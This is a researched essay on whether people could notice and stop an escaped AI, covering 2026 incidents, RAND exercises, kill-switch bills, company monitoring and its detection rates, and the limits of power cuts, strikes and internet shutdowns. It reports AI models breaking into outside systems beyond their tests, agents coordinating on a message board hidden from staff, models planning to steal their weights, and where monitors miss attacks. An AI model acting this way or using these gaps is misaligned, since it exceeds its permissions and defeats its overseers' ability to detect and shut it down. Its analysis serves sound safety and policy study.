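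Surviving without people depends on robots that can maintain a power supply, move parts between sites and repair one another, even when something breaks in a way none of them has seen before. Ten thousand of today's humanoids would probably wear out within a few years, and an AI that had only those would then lose power. Ten thousand might be plenty if future robots can keep one another working indefinitely.

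## Would people notice and act in time?

An escaped AI would gain time before anyone noticed it, while people worked out that an AI was responsible, and while they argued about what to do. Incidents in 2026 suggest that AI companies can take weeks or months to notice what their own models have done, although an AI that did serious damage would probably be noticed sooner. It is harder to say how quickly governments would act. They have sometimes shut down very expensive systems within hours, but in response to dangers they already understood.

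### Noticing

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models were breaking into Hugging Face's systems from July 9 to July 13, 2026. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until July 20, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the programmer Willison.

A smaller mistake went unnoticed for much longer. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received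 "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic seems to have spent most of that time unaware of the tip, rather than deciding whether to report it.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others that had minimal real-world impact. The small impact probably helps explain the delay, since somebody would have had a reason to ask where the tip came from if it had sent detectives after an innocent person.

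Companies also keep far more records of their models' actions than anyone can read. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth case among them, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and the search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. So a company can check its records thoroughly once it knows what to look for, but the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

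In the Anthropic cases, the company had the records all along, but the developer of an escaped AI would have no transcripts to search. The people whose computers the AI used or whose systems it damaged would have to notice it. They may be quicker than the developer if the damage is obvious, as when Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved. But they are unlikely to be quicker if the AI does nothing they would mind.

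Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page on their book's website. They expect an AI smarter than people to hide its plans until it is too late to respond, and they think a company might not notice when its model became able to escape. The 2026 incidents support their view that companies miss a lot, but are weaker evidence about deliberate hiding. In the four break-ins, the test instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, so Claude had no obvious reason to cover its tracks. A model that tried to hide would presumably take longer to find, but nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

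### Working out who did it

People would notice if machines suddenly started killing them, but a government would still need to know who or what was attacking. RAND has run an exercise, called Robot Insurgency, on what happens when a government doesn't know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, held over two months from spring 2025 with different players each time.

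Each run took two hours. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven from the most senior ranks, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones.

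In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted life across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell the players who was behind it. Every group discussed the likely culprit, because much of what they wanted to do depended on who it was.

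| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before it could spread | Essential partner |
| Nobody known yet | Protect vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to disable dangerous machines | None needed |

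Blaming the wrong attacker could do more harm than taking longer to identify the right one. If the United States blamed China for an AI's attack, it might start a war. It might also lose the help it needed most, because a government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it to help clean up the world's computer networks.

Not knowing whether more attacks were coming made the players favor more aggressive measures, even ones that would themselves be disruptive, but they had trouble turning these into orders. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down so many connected machines at once. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones but didn't know which those were. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.

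The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through machines all over the world and begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups now wanted to attack the AI and to work with other countries, including China. They were much less sure how to attack it, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, and others thought this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any of this.

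Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This isn't strong evidence that it would be, because in the scenario the AI had already spread all over the world before the players chose what to do. They also had no third turn in which to try out their decisions. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they report which concerns came up but not how many players held each view. They present the results as an initial list of issues, and intend to judge which policies are best only after many more runs.

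The result about attribution seems more reliable because it came up in every run and doesn't depend on the AI being unbeatable. But the organisers designed the first turn around attribution, so players were unlikely to ignore it.

The players also got a definite answer after a week, which may be optimistic. OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it with its own models. A government investigating an unknown AI would have less information, and foreign governments might not believe its conclusion. But some of the measures in the table's last row, such as isolating a suspect data centre, make sense whoever is responsible, so a willing government could take them before the investigation finished.

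In the exercise, everyone knew there had been an attack. In November 2026, Americans had reason to wonder whether a series of outages was one. Within about a week, Microsoft's email service failed around the world, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments. United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, as saying that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was no evidence that hackers or a foreign state were responsible for any of the problems.

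Most of the failures had ordinary, separate explanations. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that the FAA was replacing old copper wires in Arkansas when the work flooded an older system with data. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) add that Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer, and said that AI agents hadn't caused it. The NSA's trouble was indirectly connected with AI. The director of national intelligence attributed it to an urgent software update, which fixed a flaw that AI had helped to find.

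There is no evidence that the outages had a common cause or that any of them was a cyberattack. But while people were still discussing them, news came out that somebody had breached an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that it wasn't clear who was behind the breach.

Large computer systems evidently fail often enough that people could mistake the early signs of an attack for bad luck. The opposite mistake would also do harm, since a government that had shut down networks in response to the November outages would have caused far more disruption than the outages did. Most of the organisations involved could name a specific cause within days, which is somewhat reassuring, because at least some of them presumably couldn't have done so if an AI were responsible. But outsiders have to take most of these explanations on trust, and a company that hasn't investigated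 properly might sincerely blame a software update.

### Deciding to act

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would switch off a dangerous AI even if they saw warning signs. Leading models earn money, and companies don't want to lose that income. Companies also have a record of explaining warnings away. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when models in tests planned to steal their own weights, companies replied that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was artificial.

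Those replies may well have been correct at the time, but both will sound just as reasonable after they stop being true.

The blog essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* makes a more general argument about emergency stops, which it calls big red buttons. The person in charge of the button has usually spent years learning reasons not to press it, while the reason to press it is new, confusing and easy to dismiss. A shutdown harms identifiable people, such as customers, employees and shareholders, in order to spare everyone on Earth an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. People can always argue for waiting for slightly better information, and the delays add up until somebody has to decide in a hurry.

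Deciding to shut down an AI is hard even for a conscientious official. Suppose a shutdown would cost $100 billion and, if the AI is dangerous, would prevent $10 trillion of damage. Then it is worth doing whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. At 2 percent, a shutdown would on average prevent twice as much damage as it costs, but 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be false alarms, and the official would have to explain each of those to the people who paid for it. Even a shutdown that did prevent a disaster might look like a false alarm, because the disaster wouldn't happen.

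The essay gives several examples. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and it exploded, killing everyone on board. If NASA had waited, there would have been no explosion to prove the warnings right. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans resisted ordering an evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, and more than 70,000 people couldn't get out. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad because moving it indoors would have meant a long delay. By the time managers accepted that a hurricane was coming, it was too late to move the rocket.

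These cases are memorable because people waited too long to act. NASA also often postpones launches for bad weather, and few people remember those decisions. The Artemis example is more interesting than the essay makes it, because the rocket survived the storm and flew the following week. Waiting to act often works out, which is one reason experienced people keep doing it.

The essay's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the power to fire Altman and did, but pressure from people around the company brought him back within days. Those people included senior employees who stood to make millions from a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. One reader replied that the essay had this backwards, because people supported the board as long as they assumed it had a good reason and turned against it when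 none appeared. On this view, a board that switched off an AI and could show why would get its way.

That is probably right, but it makes the outcome depend on the evidence. The committee in *AI 2027* had only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4. A company could be in the same position with a real model, especially if the only proof that would convince everybody was the harm the company was trying to prevent.

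OpenAI has already faced a smaller decision of this sort. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on June 27, 12 days before the break-in began. The staff on duty investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Lost revenue doesn't explain the decision very well, because stopping a test costs a company very little compared with withdrawing a product. The staff seem to have thought the activity wasn't serious enough, a mistake people can make without any financial pressure.

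People have also stopped some systems quickly. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, and Twitter users soon worked out how to make it produce offensive messages. Microsoft switched it off after 16 hours, though staff accidentally turned it back on during testing about a week later and had to take it down again. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed releasing one called Astra. When the FAA's network failed in November 2026, the agency stopped flights nationwide, at great cost to airlines and passengers.

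None of these cases closely matches an escaped AI. Tay was an experiment that nobody depended on, and it was publicly embarrassing Microsoft. OpenAI acted after the damage was done. The ground stop is the best evidence against the argument that people would hesitate, because it shows that officials will accept huge, immediate disruption to avoid a disaster that might not happen. But they know what can go wrong when planes fly without reliable communications, and everyone in aviation accepts that the FAA can ground planes. No agency has a comparable history with AI. Companies and governments could make AI more like aviation in this respect by agreeing in advance who decides to shut a system down and on what evidence.

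### A game in which people did act

In an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players shut the AI down and still lost, unlike in the hesitation argument, where people lose because they don't shut it down. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former government figures. According to one player's account, the AI in the game went rogue so openly that the warning could not have been clearer. The players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

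The players took a few months of game time to finish. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers in different places, and the players had switched off every other AI that might have helped them against it. At the end, most of them agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to regain power.

So the players themselves judged that they had lost. The game ended before the hidden AI had done anything to beat them, and it isn't obvious that it could have. They treated it as a superintelligence, which makes almost any recovery seem possible, but it had only a few computers to run on. With the world's servers unplugged, it would also have had much less to take over than an escaped AI would find today. Other players might have called the same position successful containment without eradication.

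One game can't show how likely any of this is. The organisers choose what the AI can do, the players guess at the rest, and people who accept an invitation to an exercise about rogue AI may find a bad ending more believable than most people would. A second group could have started from the same point and won. The game is more useful for showing what people overlook, which here was the delay between the decision and the last server going off. Even a unanimous decision takes time to carry out, and a few months is long enough for an AI to move if there are still other computers it can run on.

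## Would cutting power or closing data centres stop it?

People can stop an AI that runs only in data centres they know about and control. They can end the program, disconnect the building or turn off its electricity, and none of this needs new technology. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call this "relatively technically straightforward", but say it's unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that has spread across large numbers of personal computers.

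Something close to the easy case happened on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, even those living in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled all access late that same day, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' citizenship. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department later lifted the ban because Anthropic had added safeguards. The company then switched the models back on.

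Anthropic knew where its chips were, and it obeyed the order. It also kept the weights, so it could restore the service easily. Anyone trying to shut down an escaped AI would first have to find the machines it was running on, and their owners might live in another country or not know what they were running.

### What an emergency shutdown requires

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Most of their paper covers planned restrictions on AI development, but an appendix lists what governments would need in an emergency.

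To shut the AI down this way, people would first have to find the hardware it is running on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its internet address or using tools that recognise AI-written text. If the AI has reached only a few data centres, these are easy to locate and shut off, but if many copies are running on home computers or a botnet, finding them all may be effectively impossible.

While the search went on, governments would also have to stop the AI from spreading and gathering resources. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check more strictly that each customer was a real person. Publicity campaigns could discourage people from cooperating with the AI. Before an emergency, security teams could look for weaknesses in important systems.

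If all this failed, governments would turn to last-resort measures. For an AI running on personal computers, Barnett and colleagues propose research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and very widespread cyberattacks, though they don't say that any of these would work. They also want "circuit breakers" for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread to everything connected to it. Circuit breakers might make it easier to decide to switch off an AI, because less would break, but they wouldn't stop the AI themselves.

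The paper also grades how ready each measure was in 2025. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means implementing it would take significant effort, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre | High |
| Gathering chips into registered data centres | Medium |
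| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Controls built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

Most of the measures graded "high" are ones governments could use on data centres they already know about, while those that might reach unknown machines mostly have the lowest grades. A "high" grade also doesn't mean that anyone has put the measure into practice. Tracking shipments, for example, needs no new technology, but smugglers still brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

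### Off switches that companies have built

Unplugging one computer would not turn off a powerful AI system, because the system runs on many at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Companies are instead combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agent and cut off the resources it uses.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring procedure OpenAI rebuilt after its models broke into Hugging Face. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then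 have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. It applies when any model at least as capable as one called Sol is trained or tested with tools, and whenever Astra, a stronger model, is used with tools.

The most important change is probably that staff now treat uncertainty as a reason to pause. The staff who got an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in let the test run. Microsoft similarly advises companies to have at least one way to contain an AI incident within an hour of declaring it, without waiting to find out the cause.

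An hour leaves little margin. Palisade's small model needed only about 54 minutes per copy on rented machines, although its targets were easy. The hour also starts only when monitoring detects something. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring, described in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time, so on average it must have caught between about a quarter and a half of them per trial.

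OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, was more cautious because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of what went wrong. OpenAI's agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The new monitoring also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which Forlini notes doesn't always reflect their real goals.

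Businesses can also buy an off switch for their AI agents. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop a single request, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to get into other systems, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But it leaves the underlying model running, so it could keep an escaped AI out of one company's systems without affecting the chips the AI was using.

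### A lock inside the chip

Company off switches work only on machines or accounts that the company controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, proposed getting around this with AI chips that need a valid licence to run. If licences expired regularly, the authorities could disable a chip by not renewing its licence, even if they didn't know where it was, which no other measure in this section allows.

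Axios reports that versions of the lock already exist, but CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. This may be why Barnett and colleagues still gave controls built into chips their lowest grade. CNAS also says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the lock.

Even a perfect lock on new chips would do little about those already installed. If every chip sold from the start of 2027 had one, a thousand copies of Kimi K3 would still need fewer than one in a thousand of the unlocked chips already running. The lock would restrict a very large system much sooner. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, locked chips would make up more than 60 percent of it after one year and about 85 percent after two. An AI that wanted to keep up with the leading companies would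 soon need locked chips, but one that only wanted to survive could use old chips for as long as they lasted.

### Who could order a shutdown

American developers have no legal duty to keep a working off switch, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In July 2026, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require them to have one. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous system.

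In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) uses the June order to Anthropic to argue for the bill. Lieu says officials had to improvise with a trade law that wasn't written for AI emergencies and gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This is Lieu's reply to the possible objection that the order proved the government already has the power it needs.

The AI kill switch bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but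 these exclusions mean it probably wouldn't have covered that incident, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic spends around $110 million a day on computing, so a leading company could afford to ignore the order for a while, though it would have other reasons to comply. More fundamentally, a developer can switch off only the machines it controls, so an order to Anthropic would not stop a copy of Claude running in somebody else's data centre.

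Britain considered a power better suited to that case. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, set out an amendment that would have let a minister order the emergency shutdown of data centres or the AI systems running in them. The government opposed it in September 2026. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government opposed the amendment because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model was available elsewhere.

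That is a good argument against relying on a national off switch, but a weaker one against having it. If an escaped AI had copies in British data centres, closing the centres would remove those copies and leave other countries with fewer to deal with. Several countries with off switches could also use them together.

Governments have been more willing to seek powers over companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The European Union gained powers in August to inspect models, fine their providers and restrict their access to the European market, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Lieu's office. These powers could put pressure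 on a developer before an AI escapes. After an escape, the owners of the machines it runs on matter most, and they may never have signed a contract with an AI company.

### What closing data centres would leave running

If governments closed every large site on Epoch AI's map, more than half of the world's AI computing power would still be running. At the end of 2026, that remaining power would be over 700 times what a thousand copies of Kimi K3 need. Many of the closed sites would also have had nothing to do with the escaped AI.

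Closing a data centre to stop an AI would also disrupt the other people who depend on it. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, directly damaged 96 systems, but all 647 systems at the site went offline, including postal banking and digital identity services. Many were still down weeks later. A cloud data centre may have thousands of customers, few of whom have practised moving to another site at short notice.

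An operator that knows which machines the AI is using can avoid most of this damage by switching off only those. Otherwise, it has to choose between shutting down the whole building and letting the AI run while staff investigate. The choice is easier at a site that only trains AI models, because fewer people depend on it from hour to hour.

### Cutting off a region's electricity

A government that knows which building an AI is in can cut power to that building alone and send someone to turn off the generators. Blacking out a whole region makes sense only if the AI's machines are somewhere in it and nobody can find them. No government has tried this against software, so the evidence comes from accidents.

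The best recent example of a widespread power cut is the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. Shortly after half past twelve, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Power stations disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage higher, and within seconds almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Trains stopped, people got stuck in lifts and shops couldn't take card payments. Mobile networks worked at first, then gradually lost coverage as the batteries at the masts ran down. Within five hours, the internet company Cloudflare measured internet traffic about 80 percent below normal in Spain and 90 percent below normal in Portugal. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost at about €1.6 billion, and the authorities linked several deaths to the blackout.

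Most large data centres stayed on throughout the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Data centres have batteries that last for minutes, long enough for their diesel generators to start, and usually have enough fuel for one to three days. Power came back after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The authorities would have had to keep Spain dark for more than four times as long, and block diesel deliveries, to shut down a site with three days of fuel. Some big AI sites also have their own gas turbines, so cutting off the grid wouldn't stop them.

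A regional power cut would affect homes, shops and phones within hours, and the machines best suited to running a large model would be the last to shut down. It would work better against small models on ordinary computers, which rarely have any backup power except a laptop battery. Barnett and colleagues suggest studying power cuts for this case. But when the power returned, the computers would come back on with the AI's files still on them, and somebody would have to clean each machine before it reconnected. The history of the Conficker worm suggests that many people wouldn't bother, though they might try harder after a week without power.

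Restarting a grid, known as a black start, is also difficult. Most power stations need electricity from outside before they can produce any. Operators begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric plants, and each of these supplies a small island of power lines and customers. They must add customers in steps that match the available supply, or the island fails again. Then they synchronise the islands and connect them.

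Spain recovered from its 2025 blackout in less than a day, with France and Morocco sending power across the border. If several countries shut down their grids at once, they would have less outside help. A blackout lasting several days could also drain the batteries that operate substation switches and keep engineers in contact with one another. So a power cut long enough to stop the data centres would be harder to recover from than Spain's.

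### Bombing data centres

The best-known proposals for attacking data centres are meant to prevent dangerous AI systems, rather than catch one that has escaped. Yudkowsky made the first in *Time* in March 2023. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI that could give it lasting dominance. Their methods would range from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

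A large data centre is a reasonable target if the aim is to stop a training run, because it takes years to plan and build, satellites can see it, and a rival that lost it would have trouble finding thousands of spare chips. An escaped AI doesn't need anything so large. If even one copy has moved elsewhere, destroying the original site may achieve very little.

Armies have already damaged data centres in war. Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia hit a government data centre with a cruise missile. Just before the invasion, Ukraine had changed its law to let the government store data outside its own buildings, and it moved much of that data to cloud servers abroad. In March 2026, during the war of the United States and Israel with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures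 and water damage from firefighting. Customers lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions.

Conventional weapons can disable a data centre. But in both wars the owners limited their losses by keeping data or programs in other countries, and an AI with copies in several countries would have the same protection from the start.

The RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers nuclear pulses and an internet shutdown but leaves conventional strikes on power plants or computing sites out of its main analysis. Vermeer wanted measures that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. An initial look suggested that such strikes would be hard to extend worldwide, and he excluded high-powered microwave weapons for the same reason.

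He doesn't explain this in detail, but some of the difficulties are clear. An air force can hit only the sites it has located, and after the first wave of strikes it would have to look for smaller and smaller ones. Many of the largest sites are in the United States, where the police could close them without air strikes. Others are in China, which might respond to an attack with nuclear weapons.

Vermeer describes his examination as cursory, so it shouldn't count as a finding that strikes would fail. He set aside cutting power to individual data centres only because its effects are local, and he thinks such measures are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. A strike might still be useful if most of an AI's computing power was at one known site and the country controlling that site refused to shut it down. The attackers would need to be fairly sure that the rest of the AI was too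 small to matter. They would also have to convince the other country of this, preferably before the strike, and if they could do that, they might be able to persuade it to close the site itself.

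## Would shutting down the internet stop it?

Governments that couldn't find an escaped AI's machines might instead cut the connections between them. Disconnected copies of the AI couldn't spread to new machines, divide up work, earn money or do damage outside their own building. But everyone else uses the same network, so a shutdown would disconnect them too.

Vermeer examined an internet shutdown for RAND, alongside nuclear pulses and AI tools built to fight a rogue AI. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he noticed that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. He asked whether the United States could shut down the whole internet alone and at short notice, against an AI that had already spread worldwide. He concluded that a temporary, incomplete shutdown might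 be possible with great difficulty. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove the copies some other way.

### Why the internet has no main switch

The internet consists of separate networks that have agreed to carry one another's traffic. Phone companies, universities, governments and large firms run them. Vermeer puts their number at about 200,000. He looked at three layers of the system: the routing of traffic between networks, the directory that turns names into addresses, and the physical buildings and cables.

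No central authority controls how the internet routes traffic. Each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass this on, and every network chooses its own paths from the information it receives. A few very large companies provide the backbone, and if they all stopped carrying traffic at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. A US government order to American companies might cut the United States off from other countries while leaving those countries connected to one another. Network operators also watch for sudden route changes, and their systems may automatically reverse or ignore them. Vermeer adds that a very capable AI might find its own paths through smaller networks and private links.

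The directory, called the domain name system, translates memorable names, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. At the top are 13 root servers, which tell other computers where to look up names ending in .com, .org and so on. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer thinks the directory may be the easiest layer for the American government to control. However, each root server is really a group of machines, nearly 2,000 in total, spread around the world.

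Turning off all the root servers would have little immediate effect, because most lookups never reach one. An internet provider's server stores recent answers and reuses them until they expire, and some network administrators keep a copy of the root servers' list. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day, as the stored answers expired.

Websites and email would then stop working for people, but an AI might barely be affected. It could keep a list of the numerical addresses it needed, including those of its other copies, and connect to them directly. Vermeer calls the directory "a solution to a human problem". The United States could shut down the directory more plausibly than any other layer of the internet, but a capable AI needs that layer least.

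No software can send data through an unplugged cable, but there are a great many cables to unplug. Networks exchange traffic in buildings called internet exchange points, and the Internet Society counts more than 1,500 of them. More than 600 undersea cables were in use or planned in early 2025. Big technology companies also have private links, including undersea cables, that bypass the public exchanges, and satellites bypass both the exchanges and the cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything fast enough to matter. Disconnecting the exchanges alone would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country, and much of the traffic would probably take other routes.

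His conclusion depends partly on his choice to study what one country could do in a hurry. If every government shut down its own part of the internet, nobody would need to control the backbone or the root servers from Washington. Governments often shut down internet access within their own borders. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, nine more than in 2024, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. Many affected only one region or a few services, but a few have covered whole countries.

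### Egypt and Iran

Egypt lost nearly all internet service on the evening of January 27, 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from records of internet routes and traffic. At 8 p.m. Greenwich time, the rest of the world had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Routes to a few hundred blocks disappeared over the next two hours, then routes to about 2,500 more within 20 minutes. By 11:30 p.m., only 176 blocks were still reachable. In the Los Angeles Times' *Egyptian government shuts off nearly all Internet service*, an observer named Cowie describes no sign that anyone had "flipped an off switch", because the main providers disappeared one after another.

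The most recent large example is Iran, which had two national shutdowns in 2026. The first began on January 8, during protests. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in half an hour and was close to zero less than two hours later. It mostly stayed there until January 27. The second began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until May 26. *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (AFP, 2026) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest national shutdown on record in early April, seven weeks before it ended.

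| | Egypt, 2011 | Iran, January 2026 | Iran, February–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast | Most routes gone in about 20 minutes | Traffic down nearly 90% in 30 minutes | Sharp drop on the first morning |
| How complete | 6% of address blocks still reachable | Less than 0.01% of peak traffic the next day | Well under 1% of earlier traffic |
| How long | Just over 5 days | 19 days, with brief gaps | 87 days |

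So a determined government can disconnect a country in less time than Palisade's small model needed to copy itself to one rented machine. (This counts only the time it takes to carry out the order. Deciding to give it may take much longer.)

Both governments had advantages that others lack. The Egyptian state owned much of the country's network, only a few companies had links abroad, and most of the undersea connections ran to a single exchange, so Dainotti and colleagues think a state could manipulate the system easily. Iran has had years of practice. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, reports that in 2019 the government mainly withdrew routes, as Egypt had. By 2025 it was leaving the routes in place and filtering the traffic, which let it keep chosen users online.

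The countries that have practised shutting down the internet are mostly not the ones with the chips an AI would need. The United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, has many more independent networks than those countries and no comparable experience of shutting them down.

Neither shutdown was total, partly because the governments didn't want it to be. One Egyptian provider, whose customers included the stock exchange and the national bank, stayed connected for four more days. During Iran's second shutdown, the authorities sold access called "Internet Pro" to approved groups such as technology companies and vetted merchants, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). Iran's domestic network also kept working through the war, so people could still reach Iranian websites.

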